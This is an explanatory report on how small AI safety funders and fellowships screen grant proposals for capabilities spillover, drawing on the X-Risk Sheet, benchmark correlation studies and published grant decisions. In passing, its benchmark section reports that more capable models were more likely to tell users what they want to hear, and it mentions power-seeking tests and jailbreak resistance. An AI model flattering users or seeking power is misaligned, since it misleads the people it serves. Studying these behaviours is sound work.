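# How small funders and fellowship programmes screen AI safety proposals for capabilities spillover

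## What is capabilities spillover, and who screens for it?

Capabilities spillover is a general improvement in AI systems' abilities that results from research meant to make them safer. Many sources call this a "capabilities externality", after the economic term for a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. A project funded to reduce the danger from advanced AI can help developers build more powerful systems sooner, perhaps before anyone knows how to control them.

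General capabilities are abilities useful across many tasks, such as reasoning, planning, prediction and coding. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, warns that work on a safety goal can improve these abilities as a side effect.

Truthfulness shows how easily this happens. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 factual questions and gets 30 wrong, all with complete confidence. One researcher trains it on better material until it gets only 20 wrong. Another trains it only to admit doubt, so it still gets 30 wrong but flags 25 of those answers as guesses. Both researchers can report a more truthful chatbot, but the first chatbot is also more useful for almost any job, while the second has mostly become easier to trust. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise split truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (whether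 a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and honesty, and advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty.

They want researchers to improve the safety-capabilities balance, meaning how much a piece of research improves safety compared with how much it improves general capabilities. They do not call capability gains bad in themselves. A more capable model can avoid some accidents, and methods that made models more accurate have also made them more robust.

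### How a safety project can speed up AI

There seems to be no standard list of the ways spillover happens. At least four are worth distinguishing because they show up differently in a proposal.

The most direct form of spillover is a reusable method. A technique developed to fix a safety problem in one model may improve any model trained with it, at any company. The best-known candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that people prefer smarter models when they judge summaries, answers and computer code, so a project meant to teach "human values" can end up teaching general competence.

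A finding can also spread without any method attached. In a hypothetical case, a researcher studying a model's inner workings to see whether it could hide its intentions might discover that a large part of the network contributes almost nothing. Engineers elsewhere could use that fact to build cheaper models without using the researcher's code. Evidence for this route is thin. The closest support is a general remark by Hendrycks and Mazeika that research can expose dead ends and set new directions for a field. They meant this as a reason to do safety research, but it applies equally to results that happen to help capabilities.

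Tools and datasets spread more widely than most papers, and small grants can pay for them. *Regranting in 2026*, by Manifund, a platform that publishes its grants online, gives some examples. In July 2023, two Manifund grantmakers gave $2,500 to Neuronpedia and $25,000 to the independent researcher Joseph Bloom. The recipients went on to produce widely used software together for interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which both build frontier models, use Neuronpedia's software. A $190,000 grant in January 2024 paid for a set of 3,600 questions about hazardous knowledge, which became the standard test for methods meant to make models forget that knowledge. Manifund counts all of these as successes, and nothing in its account suggests that they sped up AI. But they show that a grant of a few thousand dollars can help produce a tool that leading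 AI developers can use for any purpose.

The slowest route for spillover is through people's careers. A fellowship teaches someone to run experiments on large models, and that person later joins a capabilities team, whose job is to make models more powerful. MATS, a large mentorship programme for people entering AI safety, reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The other quarter could be students, ordinary software engineers or members of capabilities teams, and the published figure does not separate them. It also doesn't measure how much of the work done by a company's safety team ends up improving the company's products.

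A proposal usually describes its method and any dataset its author plans to release, so a careful reader can assess some of the spillover risk. Predicting what the author will discover, or where the author will be working in three years, is much harder.

### Who does the screening

Most of the money in AI safety passes through large foundations with specialised staff. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a 2026 digest whose figures are often best guesses, the largest of them, Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million through 226 grants in 2025 and has 70 staff in the area. Manifund made 234 grants, worth about $6 million in total, with the equivalent of one full-time employee. One person at a small funder may therefore handle as many grant decisions as a whole department at a large foundation.

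Fund managers evaluate applications and vote on grants, often part-time. The best-documented case is the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in 2026 to make way for the Transformative AI Fund. Its managers, most of whom had other jobs, decided whether a project or person got any money. EA Funds, its parent organisation, says the Long-Term Future Fund has made more than 820 grants since 2017, totalling just under $35 million, or around $43,000 each. The new fund has full-time staff, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* page gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000 per grant.

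Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has also run grant rounds for projects of all kinds. In one round, he relied on the Long Term Future Fund to judge the AI-related applications. The fund had offered to do this, and he did not consider those applications further himself, according to an announcement preserved in an archive page titled *Long Term Future Fund*.

Regrantors make grants on their own judgment from a budget that a donor or platform gives them. Manifund recruits AI safety experts as regrantors, including employees of Google DeepMind and of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025, and the platform expects to give each new one an initial budget of $50,000 to $200,000. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026. About half were for $5,000 or less, and the largest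 was $200,000.

The organisers of research camps decide which projects to host. At AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme that lasts about three months, they select the projects first and then invite people to join the teams. The ninth camp had 159 participants and a staff of two, according to the organisers' *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. The eleventh, which ran from January to April 2026, had 27 projects, according to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker, an events listing. When raising money for that camp, the organisers budgeted about $61,000 for 25 projects, all of it for the salaries of two organisers. With more money they would have hired a third, partly to help one of the two evaluate technical proposals.

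Fellowships spread the decision among more people. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the programme's largest so far. A mentor is an established researcher who supervises fellows and usually sets or approves their projects. Fellows' freedom varies by mentor. One group that builds cybersecurity tests assigns the direction of the work, while others offer a list of projects and also take suggestions. For the 2027 summer cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 of computing, along with housing and food, so admitting one fellow costs about as much as an average grant from the Long-Term Future Fund.

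MATS also employs research managers, who support fellows and mentors with planning and progress but do not lead the research. They meet most fellows and mentors every week, so they can see how projects change. Fellows have also traditionally written a research plan midway through the programme. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, says this covers the threat that motivates the work, a theory of change and a plan for the project.

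### Why it is hard to judge in advance

A theory of change is the chain of steps by which a project is supposed to reduce risk. In a study of deception in AI models, for example, the researcher might find a pattern inside the model that appears when it deceives. Engineers would then build a detector for that pattern, companies would install the detector, and it would catch a dangerous model before release. Each step is a guess when the application arrives. Any spillover is also a guess, and it may come from the same steps, since what the researcher learns about the inside of the model could help someone improve it.

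A proposal's wording may not show whether the work would also advance capabilities. "We will make models more truthful" describes the work of both researchers in the chatbot example. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring a method's effect on safety and on general capabilities. This is sensible once a method exists, but a fund manager with a four-page application has nothing to measure. A fellowship may select people and a broad research agenda before there is a project to screen. One MATS mentor aims to settle on a topic with fellows by the second week, and in the programme's largest group fellows spend about a week trying out projects before they state their preferences.

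Early-stage funders plan for uncertainty. EA Funds expects most grants from its new fund to achieve little or nothing, with an occasional large success making up for the rest. This reasoning works well when the worst outcome is a wasted grant, but less well when there is downside risk, the chance that a project makes the world worse. If a $30,000 project gives every AI company a better training method, the harm isn't limited to the $30,000 spent.

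Spillover also depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the grant or project. If a company's own engineers would have found the same training method a month later, the project brought it forward by only a month. The safety benefit should be discounted in the same way. A fellowship can keep someone out of capabilities work, at least for a while, as well as prepare them for it. When Rocket and colleagues asked MATS participants what they would have done that winter without the programme, 21% said they would have worked at a technology company outside alignment research, and one thought they would probably have taken a research engineering job at an AI lab. These answers can't be checked against what would actually have happened.

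Screeners rarely have long to consider spillover. Bergal (2023), in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, written as she stepped down as its chair, reported that managers generally worked three to ten hours a week. In the year to March 2023, the fund received 878 applications and funded 263. In Zhang's *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)*, one of the fund's staff put its capacity at around 1.5 full-time employees. Assuming a 2,000-hour working year, that is roughly three and a half hours per application, including correspondence and administration, and spillover was only one of the things to consider in that time. Most applications went to one manager for evaluation and then to the chair for a second look. Mentors know their projects far better, but they also have little time. In the winter 2023-24 cohort, the median fellow's mentor spent two hours a week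 communicating with them about all aspects of their work.

The reader of an application may also know little about its subfield. The grants on Manifund's list range from interpretability software to a feature film and a study of how to reduce the need for sleep. The outgoing head of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers rarely develop deep knowledge of any area without many years of prior experience. The fund therefore relied on people who spent most of their week doing research or running organisations, which gave it expertise but left those people less time for grantmaking. In a comment on Bergal's reflections, a former manager recalled that managers with very little time relied heavily on their personal networks and on other people's impressions of applicants.

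Screeners also learn little from their mistakes, because few find out what they were. Zhang told rejected applicants that funding work for the long-term future gives worse feedback than most kinds of selection, and that the fund would very likely keep getting decisions wrong. Outsiders have little information either. As chair, Bergal stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants because evaluating applications was already overwhelming the fund. About 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it did not report publicly at all.

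In 2026, Manifund reviewed its early grants, but it was raising money at the time and was looking for successes. Its evidence of success included later funding, growth and use by leading AI companies. A safety tool that also sped up capabilities work could show all of these.

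## What tests tell a safety project from a capabilities project?

Applicants can claim some safety benefit for almost any project that makes AI more reliable, so funders can't learn much from that claim when comparing proposals. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed a stricter test, that safety research should make AI systems safer than they would have become anyway as they grew more capable.

### The safety-capabilities balance

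Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that a smarter model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong goal. They borrow a distinction from moral philosophy between intellectual and moral virtues. Someone can be knowledgeable, quick-witted and rigorous without being honest or kind. Making a model more intelligent therefore doesn't reliably make it safer, even if its score on a safety test goes up.

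They illustrate this with three imaginary models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores better than A on a safety measure and is no more capable. Model C also scores better than A but is more capable. The researchers behind B and C could both announce a safer model, but only B is a clear improvement. C's extra capability might add to the safety benefit or outweigh it, and the safety score doesn't show which.

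Ordinary capabilities research can also raise safety scores. An agent that better understands its surroundings, for example, can do more and is less likely to cause accidents. If a funder asked only whether a project helps safety, much mainstream AI research would qualify.

A researcher with a working method can apply the stricter test by measuring two things. One is the method's effect on a safety score, such as how well a model resists inputs designed to fool it. The other is its effect on something that tends to rise with general capability, such as accuracy at recognising photographs or reward in Atari games. If the safety score improves and the capability measure hardly moves, the researcher has something like model B.

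Hendrycks and Mazeika tried this on anomaly detection, the task of flagging inputs unlike those a model has seen before. They plotted image-recognition models by their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and by how well they detected anomalies. More accurate models were generally better at both. One method raised both scores, but it improved detection only about as much as the general trend predicted, so it added no safety beyond what usually comes with higher accuracy. The plot also showed that researchers can improve detection without much gain in accuracy.

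### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose a new training method lifts a model's score on a safety test from 80 to 86, and its accuracy on general tasks from 75 to 78. Suppose also that among past models, each extra point of accuracy came with 1.5 extra points on the safety test. The calculation is then:

- Expected safety gain: 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 points
- Extra safety gain: 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 points

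Three-quarters of the headline improvement is what a more accurate model would probably have achieved anyway.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 1.5. The extra gain doubles to 3 points if past models gained only one safety point per accuracy point, and disappears if they gained two. A researcher with ten past models scattered loosely around a trend may be unable to rule out any of these three rates. Test scores also have ceilings, so a trend among models that scored between 50 and 70 may not hold at 86.

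Even a reliable figure for the extra gain would not measure spillover. The method still made the model three points more accurate, and every developer who adopts it may get a similar boost. A second method might raise the safety score only from 80 to 81.5 and leave accuracy at 75, giving the same extra gain with no measured spillover. Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to improve the balance between safety and capabilities, and suggest that more cautious ones avoid capability gains altogether. The first method meets the looser standard but not the stricter one, so a funder who adopts this test has to decide which standard to apply.

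### The X-Risk Sheet

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a questionnaire for researchers to complete about their own papers. They call it an X-Risk Sheet, "x-risk" being short for existential risk, one that could permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Six of its 15 questions concern the safety-capabilities balance. Two of them need a written answer:

- How does the work improve safety more than it improves general capabilities?
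- What is one way in which it could speed up general capabilities or bring existential risks closer?

The other four are boxes to tick:

- Does the work make progress on a task that capabilities researchers already study?
- Does it help with any of a long list of general goals, which includes prediction, efficiency, reasoning, planning, helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions?
- Among people, does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the skill in question?
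- Does the work advance safety along with, or as a result of, other capabilities?

A tick counts against the work but doesn't rule it out, and the sheet has no pass mark. The question about people is the least obvious of the four. Humans are the existing example of general intelligence, so if clever people tend to be good at a task, a project that makes a machine better at that task may also be improving general intelligence.

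The 2022 paper includes completed sheets for five earlier papers, two of which Hendrycks and Mazeika had co-written. One of those two introduced Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text-based adventure games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. In answer to the question about speeding up capabilities, Hendrycks and Mazeika disclosed that the researchers had modified a widely used software library to generate text more efficiently, and that this contributed to general capabilities research. Someone reading a proposal for the games would have had little chance of predicting this. Efficiency is on the list of general goals, but Hendrycks and Mazeika left that box empty, reasoning that other tools already offered similar speedups. That counterfactual argument is reasonable, but another researcher could have ticked the box on the same facts.

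Other answers are less detailed. One of the five sheets covers a paper proving that, under certain assumptions, optimal agents tend to seek power. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered "N/A" to the question of how the work might speed up capabilities or bring risks closer. They had included the question to make authors look for weaknesses in their own work. They may be right that the theorem is harmless, but they gave this answer without looking for any weaknesses.

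*A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper, gives a longer answer that is no easier to use, because a reviewer could not check either of its claims. It concedes that bad actors could use the framework to direct AI more comprehensively, but dismisses the concern because hostile nations already seem to understand this. It also says the framework could help general capabilities only in the way that any comprehensive model of society might.

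The most candid sheet accompanies *The Expertise Problem*, an RLHF paper in which Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) studied what happens when the people who judge a model's behaviour have different areas of expertise. They trained simulated agents on feedback from four artificial teachers, each reliable on a different part of the task. A simulated walker earned an average final reward of 890 when it learned from the teacher who knew most about each question, compared with 259 when the teacher was chosen at random. They wrote in the sheet that better methods of this kind could further improve leading AI systems, and could also let people with less expertise train such systems for harmful purposes. They expected the work to reduce existential risk on balance but said they were uncertain. They added that the details of their project were unlikely to change the mind of anyone with strong views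 on whether this line of research does more for safety or for capabilities, a dispute that a later section covers.

If a funder scored these sheets, Daniels-Koch and Freedman would probably get the worst score because they answered the questions most fully. A sheet like this is better for starting a conversation with an applicant than for screening out applications.

Another question on the sheet is whether the work trades off strongly against general capabilities or economic usefulness. This counts against a project because companies under competitive pressure may not adopt a method that makes their products worse. For example, adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs that would fool it, originally lowered accuracy on ordinary images and made training considerably more expensive. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore judged that it improved the safety-capabilities balance, but they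 acknowledged that most real-world image classifiers don't use it, for the same reasons. A funder that prefers projects with no capability benefit at all may fund methods that nobody adopts.

### Which safety scores track capability

The worked example assumed that someone knew how closely a safety score had followed capability in the past. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this for dozens of safety benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. The title is a term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika were among its authors, so the study extends their earlier argument but isn't an independent check on it.

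The method has three steps.

1. Give every model a capability score. The researchers ran 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense, and put the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique that finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That one combination accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results. Each model's capability score is its position on it, from 4.85 for the best to −7.56 for the worst.
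2. Run the same models on a safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer.
3. Compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If the most capable model is also the safest, the second most capable is the second safest, and so on, the correlation is 100%. If the order is exactly reversed, it is −100%. A figure near zero means that one ranking says little about the other.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues note that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, correlate at 81.5%. Pairs of capability tests correlated at 67.5% on average. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

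| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Reasoning about sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
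| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
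| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

The researchers counted around half of the safety benchmarks as closely tied to capability, so a developer could raise its scores on those simply by training a larger model. The benchmarks with negative figures measured problems that got worse as models improved. For example, more capable models in this group were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Those problems look like better targets for safety funding because ordinary progress is unlikely to solve them.

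Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended calibration as a safety goal, but Ren and colleagues found that its correlation with accuracy in chat models depended heavily on which of two common measures they used. The correlation was 20.1% for root mean squared calibration error, which measures only the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and 95.5% for the Brier score, which also rewards correct answers. An applicant who promised to improve calibration and planned to report Brier scores could therefore succeed just by making the model more accurate.

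Ren and colleagues also found that robustness tests differ in whether they track capability. Scores on ANLI, an older test, tracked it, but resistance to jailbreaks did not. They list plausible arguments for both results. A person who becomes resistant to poisons doesn't become more intelligent, but a model must understand its inputs better to resist tricks. The researchers concluded that people cannot reliably work out from first principles which benchmarks track capability. This is a problem for small funders, because proposals consist mostly of such arguments. The researchers also suggest that some people present capabilities research as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, though they give no evidence of how often this happens.

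A fund manager can still make some use of these figures. If an applicant plans to measure success with TruthfulQA, the manager can learn from a few minutes' reading that a higher score alone would be weak evidence of success. The manager could then ask for a second measure, or ask the applicant to compare methods on the same underlying model.

A correlation across models describes the benchmark, and a particular project may behave differently. Someone could raise a model's TruthfulQA score with a method that has no other effect, or find a defence against jailbreaks that also makes training cheaper. Ren and colleagues similarly note that the Brier score may isolate calibration well enough when a researcher compares techniques on a single model. They also warn that a low correlation does not show whether a benchmark is any good.

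### What later studies found

The 2024 figures come from openly available models that are now at least two years old, and such figures can change. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools). In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and decides whether its behaviour was unsafe.

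R-Judge's correlation with capability, measured by the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, depended on how the answers were scored. It was 76% with R-Judge's official score, which combines how many unsafe records a model identifies with how often its "unsafe" labels are correct. It was 16% with a score that counted only how often the model correctly labelled safe behaviour as safe. Another weakness of the official score is that a program that answered "unsafe" every time would have beaten five of the 21 models.

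The results also depended on which models were tested. That 16% had been 85% in the first nine models Wang and colleagues tested. In another comparison, of seven models, those better at recognising safe behaviour on R-Judge seemed to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −64%. Across 18 models, the correlation was only 2%. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups showed a correlation of at least 50%, positive or negative.

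These results don't overturn the earlier study, because a correlation above 80% across 26 models is unlikely to be due to chance. But one near 40% could easily land on the other side of that figure with a different set of models, so a funder shouldn't use 40% as a cutoff for accepting or rejecting proposals.

Safety may also not be a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that those claiming to measure the same capability ranked models in similar orders, while those claiming to measure the same safety concept did not. The paper doesn't treat this as a sign of bad tests, since many safety concepts may have several separate parts. Even so, an improvement on one safety benchmark is weak evidence of improvement on another that claims to measure the same concept. In the worked example, a different safety test might have shown a fall instead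 of the rise from 80 to 86.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) goes further and questions whether a model has a safety level independent of how it is used. By its reasoning, GPT-5 might rate as less safe than the far weaker GPT-2 because only GPT-5 can help with weapon design. Safety also depends on who uses a system and in what setting, so a method's effect on safety could differ between companies, even though its effect on accuracy might be much the same everywhere.

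### One funder's rule

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) made a version of this test a condition of funding. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, excluded projects that would make systems safer "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics" unrelated to safety, such as accuracy on standard tasks. The call offered $20 million over two years in partnership with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the associated foundation Good Ventures. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

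The rule needs no benchmark data, so a reviewer can apply it to a written plan, but the word "primarily" makes it hard to apply. In the worked example, 4.5 of the 6 points matched the trend for more accurate models. The project would qualify if the method improved safety directly and accuracy rose for some other reason, but not if greater accuracy caused those points. Before the research begins, the reviewer can judge this only from the applicant's explanation.

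The rule also concerns where a safety benefit comes from, and sets no limit on how much the work may advance capabilities. A project with a large, direct safety benefit could qualify even if it also gave every AI company a better training method. NSF required each proposal to have sections on the system's components, the rationale, a safety plan and how the researchers would validate their results. None of these sections had to include an estimate of the effect on general capabilities.

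NSF was a large funder. Its smaller category of grant went up to $800,000, nearly 19 times the average grant at the Long-Term Future Fund, and applicants had up to 15 pages to describe their project. But its wording on scope was a single sentence, and a fund that receives four-page applications could use it too.

### Where the tests fall short

The main obstacle to screening proposals is timing, because neither safety nor capability effects can be measured until there is a method to test. A funder can ask in advance which safety score the applicant expects to improve, which capability measure they will report beside it, and what result would make them reconsider publishing. A small pilot could supply early numbers. A fellowship project that lasts a few months may not produce its first real measurements until it is nearly over.

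Much safety research never produces a suitable score. A theorem about power-seeking agents has no accuracy score, and neither does an essay on how companies should govern AI. Ren and colleagues left out transparency research (which includes interpretability), anomaly detection and work on hidden backdoors in models because these areas had no well-established benchmarks. Small funders and fellowships support a lot of interpretability work, so they can't use the correlation figures to screen some of their typical projects.

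The second measurement can also miss spillover in projects that do have numbers. In another invented case, a method for making models more honest leaves accuracy unchanged but halves the cost of training. It would look like model B on a plot of safety against accuracy, but a developer could spend the savings on a larger model. Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice covers this case because it says researchers should measure whether others could use the method to increase capabilities. That is much harder to establish than whether accuracy rose in one experiment. The measurements also leave out spillover through findings, shared software and careers.

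Some researchers reject the premise that safety work should avoid advancing capabilities. They argue that certain long-term safety problems can be studied only in systems that reason or plan better than current ones. Daniels-Koch and Freedman make a related argument for their work on training AI systems from human feedback. They argue that AI systems learn most easily where success is simple to measure, such as getting people to click on advertisements. Better training from feedback could help these systems keep pace at tasks where success is hard to define, including safety research. On this view, capability gains at those tasks can benefit safety.

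Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of important and neglected safety problems are open to study. General capabilities work is not neglected, so safety researchers can leave it to the rest of the field and use the results when they arrive. They are also sceptical of teams that want to race ahead because they trust their own motives. They doubt any team could reliably keep a large lead, and think the extra resources might reduce risk more if they went to safety research.

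The reply is persuasive for general abilities such as reasoning and coding, where a $40,000 grant would add almost nothing to what large companies already spend. It is weaker for the kind of ability that Daniels-Koch and Freedman describe, because companies may have little commercial reason to develop it. A fund manager could ask an applicant who proposes to build such an ability whether anyone else is likely to build it soon. If so, the safety project can probably wait until then. If not, the grant would create the new capability along with any safety research it made possible, and the manager would have to judge whether the research justified creating the capability.

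## How do small funders screen proposals?

At the Long-Term Future Fund, that judgment started with a single fund manager. Before the fund closed in 2026, its managers published accounts of their grants for years. Those accounts show how an application moved through the process and where a worry about capabilities could have stopped it.

### From application to decision

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager called the "principal investigator" assessed each application's benefits, drawbacks and cost, according to the fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023). That manager then scored the application from −5 to +5. Other managers could add their own scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average was above a threshold. The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It had ranged from 2.0 to 2.5, but a shortage of donations had raised it to 2.9 by August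 2023.

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund divided its money through a mixture of independent votes and group discussion. In 2021 it began accepting applications all year round, as Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021*. Applications then rose from an average of 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023, according to the report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which covers 16 months of grants.

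The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report is the best account of how the fund investigated applications. Managers read applicants' earlier work, interviewed some of them, and asked other researchers for references. Managers who were too close to an applicant stayed out of the final discussion and vote, as Evan Hubinger did for a researcher he was mentoring. One manager estimated that evaluating a typical $20,000 project well enough to fund it might take ten hours. By 2023 the fund had only about three and a half hours of staff time per application, though many were rejections that needed less work.

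In a hypothetical disagreement about spillover, three managers score a proposal for a method that makes models more honest. Two give it +4. The third gives it −1 because she thinks AI companies would use the method to build better products sooner. The average is 2.33, so the fund rejects the proposal if the threshold is 2.5 but approves it if the threshold is 2.0. Her objection is equally good in both cases, but it changes the outcome only when the fund is short of money and sets the higher threshold. If she doesn't score the proposal, the average is 4 and the fund approves it at either threshold.

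*Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) describes a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites and other infrastructure for people in AI safety. The principal investigator strongly supported the grant. Two other managers looked at it in detail and doubted that it was good enough, but the fund voted to approve it. Zhang explained that the fund leaned towards funding a project when one manager was very excited and the others were more neutral, because this was more likely to find the occasional great success than seeking consensus.

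The policy is less reassuring about spillover, because a manager who is excited about a technique may be right that it is powerful but underestimate how much it would help a company build more capable AI. The policy does at least distinguish neutral colleagues from opposed ones.

The Long-Term Future Fund also would not support projects that its managers believed were "net harmful in expectation", however much money it raised. This meant harmful on average, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A project with a 30% chance of doing harm could still pass this rule if the likely benefits were large enough.

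Even a full list of scores wouldn't show how often this rule mattered. Managers mostly tried to judge whether an application would reach the threshold, and they scored clear failures less precisely. A score of −2 could therefore mean that a project was harmful or just that it was well below the threshold.

The acceptance figures don't show much about how the fund screens for capabilities spillover either. Between May 2023 and March 2024, the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications, according to Zhang and colleagues. It turned down 153 of the rest as "desk rejections", which fund managers usually make without a full evaluation. Some of those applicants may have proposed capabilities research under another name, but the published totals don't include reasons for rejection.

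### Where the fund named capabilities as a concern

The clearest published example is a $40,000 grant to Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid for work on activation addition, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity while it runs, without retraining. The researchers had already done the main experiments and published them online. The grant paid for outside writers to help turn the results into academic papers.

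Zhang and colleagues gave several reasons in favour: the research was good, academic criticism would make the field more rigorous, and publication might encourage mainstream machine learning researchers to work on alignment. Zhang also warned that the work might have "significant negative capabilities externalities", because more steerable models could be easier to sell, which could speed up the development of more capable systems. He said the same concern applied to RLHF and to Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback based on written principles.

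Zhang guessed that the fund had made the right decision. But he wrote that he and other managers often found it hard to decide whether to support useful alignment work with this kind of side effect, and that getting these decisions right was "still a work in progress". He didn't estimate the spillover or explain how the managers had weighed it.

The grant was probably easier to justify because the technique was already public, so the money could affect only how many people noticed it and how soon. However, the grant was partly meant to bring the work to mainstream researchers, some of whom build commercial models. If the papers reached them, both the safety benefit and the spillover would have increased.

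Another manager, Oliver Habryka, had written about the same line of research a year earlier without raising this concern. In the April 2023 report, he explained a $220,000 stipend for Alexander Turner, who had also led a team that received $115,411 for its work on steering models. Habryka disagreed with much of Turner's research direction but admired the quality of his work. He described the steering research as an obvious thing to try and wanted the field to do much more of it. He may have considered spillover and decided it was minor, but he doesn't say so in the report.

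Capabilities also came up as a reason for rejection. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Zhang, 2023) lists anonymised cases, most of them from the Long-Term Future Fund. In one, an applicant used many buzzwords and had endorsements from community members. Zhang and his colleagues read the application carefully and discussed it, but could not see how the work differed meaningfully from ordinary capabilities research. Zhang changed some details and merged some cases to protect applicants, so this may not describe a single real proposal. It still shows that fund managers did not rely on the safety label and compared the planned work with what capabilities researchers already do, much as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

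Other write-ups don't mention spillover where a reader might expect it. In 2021, the fund gave $4,950 to Kai Sandbrink, a doctoral student who planned to improve reinforcement learning algorithms using ideas from cognitive science. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, is a general method, so better algorithms could help with many tasks. Adam Gleave, the manager who wrote up the grant for Bergal and colleagues, valued it mainly as preparation for Sandbrink's career and thought the direct safety case was weak. He didn't discuss whether the algorithms might advance capabilities.

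Gleave also supported a $41,869 grant to an anonymous doctoral student who was considering work on scaling laws, the patterns by which models improve as developers add data and computing power. He saw a clear connection to forecasting AI progress. Developers also use these laws to plan larger models, but Gleave worried instead that the student might never move into safety-relevant work. He put the chance of this at around 25% over three years and said he would regret the grant if it happened.

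Thomas Larsen was unusually explicit about how he decided on a $167,480 grant to a team trying to detect dishonesty in advanced AI. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, he listed two deciding questions: whether the project would help with alignment if it succeeded, and how likely the team was to succeed. A project could do well on both questions and still help capabilities more than alignment. Larsen did think about capabilities in another way, since he hoped better detection of deception could help make the case for stopping before AI became too dangerous.

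When managers wrote about downside risk in 2021, they often meant dangers other than capabilities spillover. Habryka worried that conflict between participants at AI Safety Camp could do lasting damage. Daniel Eth considered whether legal research on dangerous biology might spread hazardous information, and Jonas Vollmer worried that a project on personal safety could make people needlessly anxious. Managers could look for these harms in an applicant's history or plans more easily than they could for spillover.

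In November 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund published fictionalised versions of projects that it had narrowly accepted or rejected. They included $65,000 to develop a test of how strongly language models pursue goals, and $6,000 to replace parts of a model with readable computer programs. The fund did not say which projects it had accepted or why, and one reader complained about being unable to tell which had passed. The fund did not mention capabilities either, but since it gave no reasons for any decision, this is not evidence that its managers ignored capabilities.

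One manager answered more frankly in 2023, when a prospective donor asked whether the fund was speeding up AI. The manager said colleagues were aware of the risk but disagreed about how much weight to give it and which projects were the most harmful. The manager also said the fund had done a poor job of tracking grants that turned out to be harmful, and so could not name the ten worst or estimate the damage. Zhang and colleagues later summarised the replies by saying that the managers could not give strong assurances, but noted that those who replied were probably more pessimistic than the fund's typical manager.

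### A written rule against speeding up AI

The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) has a more explicit policy. Members of the Long-Term Future Fund's team launched it in December 2023 to work only on risks from AI. It uses almost the same scoring system as the Long-Term Future Fund, with a threshold likely between 2.5 and 3. According to *Our grantmaking process*, the ARM Fund's managers are "particularly concerned about work that may contribute to significantly faster AI progress", because this could leave less time to develop protections. They are also wary of work that encourages complacency by making dangerous AI look safe.

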